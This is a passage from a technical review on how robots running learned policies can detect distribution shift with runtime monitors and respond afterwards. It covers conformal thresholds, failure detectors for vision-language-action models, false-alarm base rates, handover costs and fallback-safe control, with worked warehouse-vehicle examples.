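The second premise requires knowing how often each change occurs and how large it usually is. Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal noise doesn't mean an equally strong shift. In HalfCheetah, noise of 0.10 in the observations reduces return more than twice as much as the same amount of noise in the actions, but this doesn't show that observation errors deserve priority. If the vehicle's distance reading is wrong by 0.10 metres, the vehicle may start to brake 10 cm too late. If its braking force is too low by a fraction of 0.10, a stop of 34 cm becomes one of 38 cm. The first error looks more serious only because the engineers measure distance in metres. In centimetres, an error of 0.10 would be one millimetre.

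A fair comparison would use the sizes and frequencies of shifts that the robot encounters. Suppose that, in 10,000 trips, the vehicle encounters dim light on 200 and an oil spill on two. If 1% of the trips in dim light and half of those with oil end in a collision, dim light causes two collisions and oil causes one. Unless the collisions on oil were much more severe, dim light would deserve more attention, even though a single oil spill is 50 times as likely to cause a collision.

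The third premise has the best support, because Haider and colleagues measured how early a robot has to react. They replayed every episode with a drop and worked backwards to find the last moment at which stopping the arm would have prevented it. The table combines these times with the results for the detector that predicts the next state. The last two columns follow from their reported detection rates if the arm stops at the first alarm.

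| Change | Drops | Preventable by stopping | Average warning needed | Alarm in time | Drops left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the edge | 12 | 11 | 10 steps | 9 | 3 |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 19 steps | 13 | 17 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16 steps | 29 | 7 |
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 13 steps | 51 | 1 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 steps | 20 | 48 |

Detection changes how the shifts rank by risk. Without a monitor, the large box caused more drops than the heavy one. With the monitor, the large box caused one drop and the heavy box caused 17, because the arm has to handle the heavy box before its weight becomes noticeable. However, the monitor also raised an alarm in 47 of the 48 episodes in which the arm would not have dropped the large box. For the moving box, no alarm could have helped in 41 of 68 cases, because stopping the arm doesn't stop the box.

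These figures come from one simulated arm, and the order could be different on a physical robot with other sensors. An arm that measured gripper force, for example, might detect the weight sooner. Gridworld is even less like a real warehouse, since its agents move one cell at a time and have no momentum. The point about timing probably still applies there, because a vehicle can detect orange racks from across the hall but may detect oil only after it has started to brake.

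The fourth premise is the weakest. In Gridworld, a new starting side hurt DQN most, while moving obstacles hurt A2C and PPO most. In RL-ViGen's visual tests, the best method depended on whether the colours or the camera position changed. If the ranking of shifts depends on the learning method even within the same simulated task, a single ranking is unlikely to be right for all robots.

The argument still works for a particular robot at a particular site if developers rank individual changes instead of whole types. They can estimate how often each change occurs, how severe the resulting harm would be, and how much of that harm the robot could detect and prevent. For the warehouse vehicle, oil on the floor would probably rank far above orange racks, even though the racks look much less familiar. The ranking should also include policy-induced shift, although none of the three comparisons tested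 it. Developers would have to repeat the ranking whenever they changed the policy. In Gridworld, for example, replacing DQN with PPO would take moving obstacles from the bottom of the list to the top.

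## How a running robot can notice a shift

A running robot can detect a shift with a runtime monitor, which computes a score from the robot's sensor readings and commands and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The choice of score determines which shifts the monitor can detect, and the threshold determines how many false alarms it raises.

### Four warning signals

One way a robot can notice a shift is to measure how much its camera images differ from its training images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it as x̂. If engineers train it only on the robot's training images, the error ‖x − x̂‖² is small for similar images and tends to be larger for others. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) applies this to a robot that navigates by camera. The robot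 followed its neural network in familiar surroundings, where it drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. When the surroundings were novel, it went back to cautious behaviour and collected new training data.

This error would rise for the harmless orange racks but not for an invisible film of oil. Some researchers therefore try to ignore novelty that doesn't affect the decision. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) replaces an unfamiliar image with several familiar ones that it might correspond to, and gives each to the prediction network. If they all lead to the same steering command, the vehicle can drive on past the orange racks. Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, judge novelty relative to what the trained model has learned.

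Disagreement among models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks, each trained on a different sample of the same recordings, estimate the distance to a rack. On a familiar image they give 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 metres. On an unfamiliar one they give 2.1, 2.9, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.0. The average hardly changes, but the standard deviation rises from 6 centimetres to 1.4 metres. Lütjens, Everett and How combined this kind of resampling, called bootstrapping, with MC-dropout for navigation around pedestrians. MC-dropout runs one network several times and randomly switches off some of its units each time.

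Disagreement between networks can't reveal a mistake they all share. If all five networks have learned to brake for yellow tape instead of people, none will brake for a person at a crossing without tape, and their outputs will still agree.

A monitor can also compare two sources of information that ought to match. Paudel treats inconsistency between sources as one of three bases for runtime monitoring, along with past experience and uncertainty. If a knock has turned the vehicle's camera, the camera and a laser scanner will place the same box in different positions, even though neither reading is unusual by itself. The vehicle can also compare its braking commands with its measured speed to detect worn brakes. The comparison fails when both sources are wrong in the same way, as when the camera and the scanner both miss a sheet of glass.

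A robot can also compare its policy's successive plans. If a policy predicts ten actions, executes five and then predicts again, the old and new plans overlap for five actions. A detector called STAC measures how much the two plans differ over this overlap. An erratic policy produces a large difference, but STAC can miss a policy that steadily does the wrong thing, because its successive plans still agree.

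The last signal is a learned prediction of failure. Engineers record the robot's inputs, label each one by whether the vision system then performed poorly, and train a second network to predict the label. *Introspective Perception* (2016) applied this to autonomous navigation and found that predicting failure from raw sensor data worked better than using the vision model's own uncertainty. Paudel also describes a 2018 system by Gurău and colleagues that records how well a robot detects pedestrians at each location. On later visits, the robot hands control to a person where its record is poor. Both methods depend on past failures, so they may miss new kinds of failure.

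| Signal | Shifts it can register | Shifts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Visual shift, new objects, unfamiliar places that the policy drives into | Worn brakes or oil, until the robot reaches an unfamiliar state |
| Disagreement among models | Any shift that produces inputs on which the training data leave the answer open | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Inconsistency | A moved camera, a faulty sensor, or changed dynamics if the robot compares commands with movement | Errors that affect both sources alike |
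| Learned failure prediction | Any type that produces signs similar to those in recorded failures | New kinds of failure |

A change in the reward escapes all four signals if it leaves the robot's inputs and actions unchanged.

### Small errors that build up over time

A smudge on the lens may not make any single image look strange, but it distorts every image in a similar way until someone wipes it off. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier tests neglected such errors. Those tests typically added independent noise at each step or made a constant change, such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues instead used noise in which each value depends on an earlier one, for example

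Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is a fresh random number and a φ close to 1 makes errors persist. At a random moment in each episode, the noise switched from independent to correlated while its overall strength stayed the same. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed just by measuring how much noise there was.

Their detector, DEXTER, works in four steps:

1. Take the last ten states and treat each quantity in them, such as position or speed, as a separate series.
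2. Compute statistics of each series, including its median, its number of peaks and its correlation with its own past.
3. Pass these to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees built from the training data. The trees split the data at random values, and an unusual point is usually alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
4. Average the scores over all quantities to get A_t.

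A second version, DEXTER+C, accumulates the evidence. With Ā as the average score on training data, it computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

and raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues set this threshold so that 1% of ordinary episodes would cause an alarm.

Adding up prediction errors can reveal a shift that is too small to detect from a single error. Suppose worn brakes make a robot's stops 2 centimetres longer than predicted on average, but stopping distances also vary randomly by about 5 centimetres. A single long stop is poor evidence of wear. After 50 stops, the excess adds up to a metre, while independent random variation would typically add up to only about 35 centimetres.

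The main comparison was with PEDM, an earlier detector by Haider and colleagues that predicts the next state with an ensemble of models and scores the error. Nasvytis and colleagues gave PEDM the same cumulative rule. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm in Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. A value near 200 means the episode usually ended without an alarm.

| Change | PEDM with cumulative rule | DEXTER+C |
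|---|---|---|
| Strong sensor noise becomes correlated from step to step | 199 | 15 |
| Minor change in the strength of actions | 153 | 45 |
| Severe change in the strength of actions | 2 | 50 |

DEXTER+C detected the subtle changes much sooner, but it took 50 steps to detect a severe change that PEDM detected almost at once, which is too slow for a vehicle on oil. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together, which would suit a vehicle that has to detect both an oil spill and gradual brake wear. They tested only in simulation.

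### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from held-out examples. Suppose the company records 19 successful trips and notes the highest monitor score on each. In order, the scores are:

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.43, 0.47, 0.56, 0.71.

The company then chooses α, the share of successful trips on which it will accept a false alarm. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the *k*-th smallest of N scores as the threshold, with

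k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For N = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.56, so the vehicle raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds 0.56.

The next successful trip adds a twentieth score. If the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (lowest) to 20. It exceeds 0.56 only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This guarantee needs no other assumption about how the scores are distributed.

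Using the highest score on each trip matters because a monitor can raise a false alarm at every check. If it checks ten times a second and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a one-minute trip has a 45% chance of at least one.

Nineteen trips are too few for a very strict threshold. For α = 0.05 the rule selects the highest of the 19 scores, and for α = 0.01 it needs a 20th score, which doesn't exist. The company would need at least 99 successful trips to use α = 0.01. The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 trips the company might have recorded. About one set in twelve gives a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 20%.

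The guarantee also does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that produced random numbers could still have a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but would miss about nine in ten failures.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose new lamps raise every score by 0.2 without affecting how well the vehicle drives. Six of the 19 trips would then score above 0.56, so the false-alarm rate would be about 32% instead of 10%. A shift that lowered the scores would cause missed failures instead. Lee and Har therefore limit their guarantee to successful runs under the original conditions and measure performance under shift by experiment.

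### SAFE and the internal features of a VLA

Before a VLA outputs an action, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *SAFE* (2025) showed that hidden states from successful and failed runs often differ in similar ways across tasks. In one simulated run, the hidden states of the VLA π0-FAST moved into a region typical of failures when the robot dropped a pot. A detector trained on failures from some tasks can therefore detect failures on others.

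To train the SAFE detector, engineers run the VLA many times and label each complete run as a success or a failure. The simpler of its two versions passes each hidden state e through a small network *g* and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes *s_t* towards *t* in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

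The sum can only grow, so even a successful run has a higher score at the end than at the start. A constant threshold low enough to catch an early failure might therefore cause false alarms late in a good run. SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time,

δ_t = μ_t + h_t,

where μ_t is the average score of successful calibration runs at time *t* and h_t is a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that a new successful run stays below the entire curve with probability 1 − α, again assuming exchangeability.

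*SAFE* measures performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Failed simulated runs usually last until the time limit, and a detector that only measured elapsed time could look perfect, so *SAFE* cuts all runs of a task to the same length in the LIBERO tests. On tasks absent from the detector's training, the simpler version of its detector averaged 78% in simulation, compared with 74% for the best method based on distances between hidden states. It added less than a millisecond to each decision. Sampling ten action plans and comparing them made π0 take about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times.

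The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. With 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks. Successful and failed runs also looked less distinct in plots of the hidden states, perhaps because the tasks were more varied. In three of the five sets of experiments, the thresholds gave a false-alarm rate above α on new tasks, as expected when the calibration tasks differ from the test tasks.

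### Calibrating on perturbed runs

One remedy is to include likely shifts in the monitor's data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting objects to the scene, rewords the instruction, or does both, and then runs the VLA again. It needs new runs because the policy may act differently when the image changes, which edited recordings of old runs wouldn't show. It uses the new runs to train a SAFE detector and set its threshold.

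They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of detected failures, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed failures. The table shows averages over nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, under conditions that differed from the original ones.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
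| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the real robot it scored well below a rule that predicts failure every time. Even at α = 0.9, the setting with the most alarms, its F1 score was only 0.67. The rule scores 0.73 because about 58% of the test runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a monitor correctly raises no alarm. A robot that followed this rule would never finish a task, so a high F1 score doesn't make a monitor useful. A low score is still a bad sign, because a monitor with an F1 of 0.54 whose alarms are right at least 58% of the time catches at most about half of the failures.

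The ROC-AUC values in *SAFECAST* can't be judged against 0.5, the usual score for guessing, because they cover only part of the curve. For π0 on the real robot, they rise from 0.26 with SAFE to 0.38 with SAFECAST. ROC-AUC is normally the area under a curve that plots the share of failures detected against the false-alarm rate, as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. Rajaprakash and colleagues add up the area only over the thresholds that their values of α produce. If the false-alarm rate reaches only 0.4 at the loosest of these, even a perfect monitor can't score above 0.4.

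A value of 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that SAFE was worse than guessing, and it can't be compared with the 64% in *SAFE*. The problem also affects comparisons within *SAFECAST*. A monitor that guesses detects failures at the same rate as it raises false alarms. If its false-alarm rate reaches 0.5, the area is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and if the rate reaches 0.8, the area is 0.32. So a monitor can score higher just by raising more false alarms, which might explain part of the increase from 0.26 to 0.38.

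When Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied lighting, table textures and other features in simulation, detection was generally worse than with distracting objects and rewordings alone. They say that performance may still fall under changes that the perturbed runs don't resemble, and that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. The real calibration data for π0 included only 14 successful ordinary runs and nine successful perturbed ones.

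### Labels and warning time

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot carries a cup correctly for 40 seconds and then drops it, the detector is trained to treat those 40 seconds as failure too. Two monitors from 2026 are designed to avoid this, one with no extra labels and the other with a few.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, still label only the outcome of each run. They pair a failed run with a successful one and penalise the detector by

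max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where *m* is the gap they want between the two. The detector has to find at least one step in the failed run that looks worse than anything in the successful run, but it can leave the ordinary steps alone. A second penalty takes the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

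Park and colleagues tested their monitor on a real robot arm and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. On new tasks, the monitor reached 91% in one set of tasks and 97% in another, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE in each set. In simulation, it scored 84%, compared with 71% for a general vision-language model that watched the camera images. The vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while the smaller monitor took about a millisecond.

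*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) asks people to mark when the failure begins, but in only about 15% of the recorded runs. It first trains a detector on rough signs of trouble in the policy's actions: plans that contradict each other, and unusually small or large movements. People then label the runs this detector is least certain about. On new simulated tasks with π0, the final detector separated failing steps from normal ones with a ROC-AUC of 91%, compared with 77% for SAFE. With OpenVLA it reached 67%, slightly below SAFE's 68%. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

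One detector trained only on the rough signs scored 31% with π0 on new tasks, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans look steady and consistent while the robot makes no progress.

Both monitors seem to give timely alarms. Park and colleagues' monitor raised them near the start of the failure, and Ma and colleagues' monitor raised them before it on average, at the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. That average can mislead, because an alarm 3 seconds into a run that goes wrong at 30 seconds may be a false alarm that happened to occur in a failed run. Ma and colleagues leave using the alarms for intervention and recovery to future work, so their results don't show whether a robot could still prevent the failure after an alarm.

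Lee and Har detect failures without training a failure detector. They make four copies of a VLA, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and give the copies and the original the same input and starting noise. They then measure how much the models' next actions differ. The robot always executes the original's actions. They tested the method with π0.5 on 6,000 LIBERO-PRO runs. The table shows average ROC-AUC for three kinds of shift, calculated from their results for each set of tasks.

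| Monitor | Objects in new positions | New surroundings | Objects look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of hidden states (RND) | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Variation among repeated action samples | 77% | 79% | 88% |
| Disagreement among altered copies | 84% | 84% | 92% |

Disagreement among copies did best on average in all three columns, although another measure based on sampled actions, which the table leaves out, reached 87% in new surroundings. The novelty detector ranged from 54% to 97% depending on the tasks, probably because successful runs can also look unfamiliar. It did best on a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and then faced a black one, with 95% against 86% for the altered copies. Novelty and failure may have coincided more often there because the test had a single task and one obvious change.

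This method still uses some labels to set the size of the random changes. Lee and Har chose that size for the real robot from 20 successful and 10 failed runs. Changes three times as large would have reduced ROC-AUC on those runs from 75% to 40%. In simulation, the alarms also came fairly late, on average 56% of the way through the failed runs that the monitor detected.

### Why most alarms can be false

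Test sets usually contain many failures, but a robot that a company is willing to deploy should fail rarely. Suppose 1% of the warehouse vehicle's trips fail, and a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful trips. In 10,000 trips:

- 100 trips fail, and the monitor detects 90 of them.
- 9,900 trips succeed, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If half the runs failed, as in the test set for the real arm in *SAFE*, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

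A monitor with 97% balanced accuracy, the best result on new tasks in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, would have the same problem. If it correctly classified 97% of failures and 97% of successes, and 1% of trips failed, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Park and colleagues also averaged their results over α values of 15%, 20% and 25%. With a 20% false-alarm rate and 90% detection, only about one alarm in 23 would be correct at the same failure rate.

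For half of the alarms to be correct while 90% of failures are still detected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 109 successful calibration trips, all under conditions like the current ones. The higher threshold would probably also detect fewer failures.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two monitors agree. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, the pair would detect 81% of failures and raise false alarms on 0.25% of successful trips, so about 77% of alarms would be right. But two monitors that use the same camera will often be wrong together, so the real gain would be smaller.

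The rate of alarms can reveal a shift even when individual alarms are unreliable. On ordinary days, the vehicle's monitor raises about 6 alarms per 100 trips. If new conditions cause 30% of trips to fail, it raises about 30, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. A supervisor can tell from the increase that something in the warehouse has changed, even without knowing which alarms were real.

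## What the robot does after an alarm

A response to an alarm has to be safe if the alarm is correct, but many alarms are false, so it also has to cause little disruption. Sinha and colleagues point out that the robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor reports that a learned component is unreliable. Stopping is itself an action, and it can be dangerous. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and one that lands at once may come down on a busy road.

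*A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts factories with homes and cafés. Pressing the emergency stop solves the problem in a closed factory, but a robot in a home may be in physical contact with somebody. If it freezes while helping a patient out of bed, it leaves the patient only partway out.

### Handing over to a person

The pedestrian-detection system by Gurău and colleagues (2018) uses decision theory to choose between driving and handing over. As Paudel describes it, the designers assign a cost to each combination of situation and decision. Let *p* be the chance of failure if the robot continues, *L* the cost of a failure and *h* the cost of a handover. If the person prevents every failure, the robot should hand over when

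pL > h.

Suppose a failure has a loss of 1,000 and a handover has a loss of 10. If the chance of failure is 2%, continuing has an expected loss of 20, so the robot should hand over. The two options break even when the chance of failure is 1%.

Under these costs, a monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The example monitor for the warehouse vehicle raised 585 alarms in 10,000 trips, and only 90 were correct. Handing over at every alarm would cost 5,850, and the ten failures the monitor missed would cost another 10,000. Without a monitor, the 100 failures would cost 100,000.

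Whether the robot should hand over depends on how well and how quickly the person responds. If 1.5% of handovers still end in a failure, a handover costs 10 + 15 = 25, so a robot with a 2% chance of failure should continue, at an expected cost of 20. If waiting costs one point per second, as in the first warehouse example, a handover cost of 10 covers only a ten-second wait. Beyond 20 seconds, handing over costs more than continuing.

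The robot also has to estimate *p*. Gurău and colleagues extend their location records to new places that look similar, but records from the day shift may give a value much too low for the first night. Paudel raises the more basic objection that many applications can't rely on a person to step in.

### Recovery manoeuvres and limits on actions

A robot can also choose from a short list of prepared manoeuvres. Paudel describes a quadcopter system by Saxena and colleagues (2017) that learns from past failures which manoeuvre led to a recovery. When the system predicts that its vision is about to fail, it moves left or right, or turns left or right. The robot needs no human help, but its designers must have some idea of the likely failures when they write the list. For example, none of these four manoeuvres would help a vehicle skidding on oil.

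WiseML, a 2019 system by Mallozzi and colleagues, instead checks each action that a reinforcement-learning policy proposes and blocks any that would break a fixed rule, called an invariant. It also subtracts reward for violations, so that the policy learns to propose fewer such actions. Such a check can work even when the camera image is unfamiliar, as long as the rule uses reliable measurements.

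Designers still have to foresee which rules they need, and a shift can make a rule wrong. Suppose a rule limits the vehicle to speeds from which it can stop within half a metre. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the limit is 2.4 m/s. If the coefficient drops to 0.2, stopping from that speed takes 1.5 metres, so the vehicle can keep to the 2.4 m/s limit and still hit a rack.

### Plans that several models accept

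Prepared manoeuvres and rules cover only situations that somebody anticipated. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes robust imitative planning, in which the vehicle searches for a new plan that remains acceptable when its models disagree.

They train several models on recordings of an expert driver. Each model *k* computes q_k(y | x), the likelihood that the expert would follow plan *y*, a sequence of future positions, in scene *x*. The cautious version of the method chooses

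y* = arg max over y of [ min over k of log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) ],

where the last term rewards plans that end near the goal *G*. A milder version replaces the minimum with the average. OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a summary by the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the search. It starts from a random plan and repeatedly adjusts the plan to raise its combined score.

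Suppose a fallen pallet partly blocks the warehouse aisle, and three plans would bring the vehicle equally close to its goal. The table gives each plan's log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4.0 | −10 | 18.0 |
| Pass on the right | −9 | −2 | −2 | −4.3 | −9 | 10.9 |
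| Slow down behind the pallet | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5.0 | −6 | 0.7 |

A robot using only model 1 would pass on the left, as would a robot using the average of the models' scores. A robot using the cautious rule would slow down, because model 3 scores passing on the left as extremely unlike the expert. However, the scores measure resemblance to the expert, not safety, and the rule can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

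Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them in heavy traffic and on types of road that the town lacked. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| How the car scores a plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
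| Highest score of several models | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% | 50.9% |
| Average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Lowest score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

Averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest one beat using a single model on all four kinds of task. Neither was consistently better, and their roundabout results differed by only two runs out of 50. More than half of the roundabout runs still failed. Better perception alone might not have helped, since a different policy that received the simulator's true state instead of camera images failed every roundabout run.

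An extended version, AdaRIP, calls an expert when the variance of the chosen plan's scores exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5 in the pallet example, a vehicle that used the average would ask for help, while the cautious one would slow down without asking. The car follows the expert's plan and learns from it, much as in DAgger. On the hardest tasks, success rose as the car received more demonstrations. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which is always available. Filos and colleagues warn that the updated model may forget what it learned earlier.

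Planning with several models takes time. Choosing among 64 stored plans was 20 times as fast as searching for a new one and worked as well on familiar roads, but the stored plans were of no use on unfamiliar ones. Filos and colleagues also assume that the car knows its exact position and that a separate controller can carry out the plan. A car driving over oil might therefore choose a sensible plan but be unable to follow it.

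### A fallback that is ready before the alarm

If a drone starts looking for a landing site only after its vision fails, the only site within reach may be a road. To avoid this, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that keeps a safe fallback available at all times. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans several steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again.

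The fallback must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without the failed sensor. Let *f* give the next state, *w* be a disturbance such as wind, and g(x) be what the remaining sensors measure. A set X_R is a recovery set for a recovery policy π_R if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every allowed w.

For example, a drone that has landed in a field stays there with its motors off, whatever its camera shows. At each step, the controller does the following:

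1. Plan the normal route, using the position estimate from the camera.
2. Plan a fallback that uses only the reliable sensors and reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It must work for every disturbance and position error within the assumed bounds.
3. Require both plans to begin with the same action, and take that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, carry out the rest of the fallback. Otherwise, plan again.

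The normal plan and the fallback share their first action, so the fallback is still valid after the robot takes it. Keeping a fallback available also changes how the robot behaves in normal operation. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land. It slowed down beforehand, kept a landing site on the near side within reach, and crossed only once it had found a fallback that ended on the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the vision failed, the drone crashed in the strip.

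Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone prove two results. In the first, the robot respects all its safety limits if a valid plan exists at the start and the position error stays within its bound until the alarm. The second allows for an imperfect monitor. They calibrate the monitor on recorded perception faults instead of successful runs, which limits how many faults it misses. With *n* recorded faults and a chosen miss rate δ,

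P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV.

TV, the total variation distance, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the situations at the first fault differ between calibration and use. With δ = 5%, 49 recorded faults and a TV of 0, the run is safe with a probability of at least 93%. If TV is 0.3, the guarantee falls to 63%. Engineers generally can't bound TV without further assumptions, so the result suits a change that a team can sample beforehand, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe. The guarantee also requires bounded disturbances and a known model of the robot's motion, so a sudden loss of grip could invalidate it.

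The main test was a simulated aircraft that had to stay within six metres of a runway's centre line. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers ran 900 tests, all in simulation. With the total risk limit set at 10%, no run violated the safety limits. In over 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. The other stops were unnecessary, and the method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

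### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A recovery set is easy to describe for a landed drone but hard for a robot arm pulling a block out of a wobbly tower. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) learns the safe region from recordings using a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a "latent" state *z* and predicts the next state *z′* after an action.

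A second network learns a margin ℓ(z), which is negative in states that look like failures. The safety value V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

With the minimum, a future failure lowers the value even if the robot's present state is safe. A safety filter checks each proposed action in advance. If the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest safety value.

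The filter fails if the world model's predictions are wrong. In one example, a simulated car drove towards an obstacle that the training data had never shown anyone hitting. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. Seo and colleagues therefore replace the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where *u* is the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction, ε a threshold and κ a positive constant. When *u* exceeds ε, the margin becomes negative, so the filter avoids uncertain states in the same way as known failures. Conformal prediction sets ε so that few familiar movements count as uncertain.

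They tested the filter in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also avoids epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Also avoids a measure that includes random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

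Avoiding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with avoiding known failures alone, but one attempt in five still failed. Using an uncertainty measure that includes random noise led to slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished attempts, because more data can't remove such noise and the filter blocked many harmless actions.

Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that played the block game Jenga. They trained it on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure, then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with the new filter than with one that ignored uncertainty. A replay is a limited test because a person would adjust their later commands after the filter changed one, while recorded commands stay the same.

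The only guarantee concerns false alarms on familiar movements. Seo and colleagues don't prove that the robot avoids failure, and they assume that it starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbance or visual distraction. A lamp that fails during the task, for example, would violate this assumption.

### When many robots need help at once

Engineers often choose a fallback's capacity by assuming that alarms are isolated. Suppose a company runs 100 vehicles, each of which needs help once every two hours on average, and each request takes a person two minutes. The vehicles then make an average of 50 requests an hour, and three people can answer 90. If the requests are independent, the chance of more than 90 in an hour is below one in a million.

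Then the lights go out, and every vehicle needs help after each 15 minutes of driving. The staff can answer 90 requests an hour. Waiting vehicles make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only about 23 vehicles are still moving, which is enough to produce those 90 requests. The other 77 stand still for about 52 minutes at a time. At one point per second, each wait loses about 3,100 points, three times the penalty for the failure that the handover was meant to prevent. Keeping up with all 100 vehicles would take at least 14 people.

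Shared conditions can also cause failures in a fleet to cluster. A guaranteed risk of 10% per run is an average over all kinds of weather. If 20 aircraft taxi in the same storm, their failures may all happen that day, even though the average risk is still 10%.

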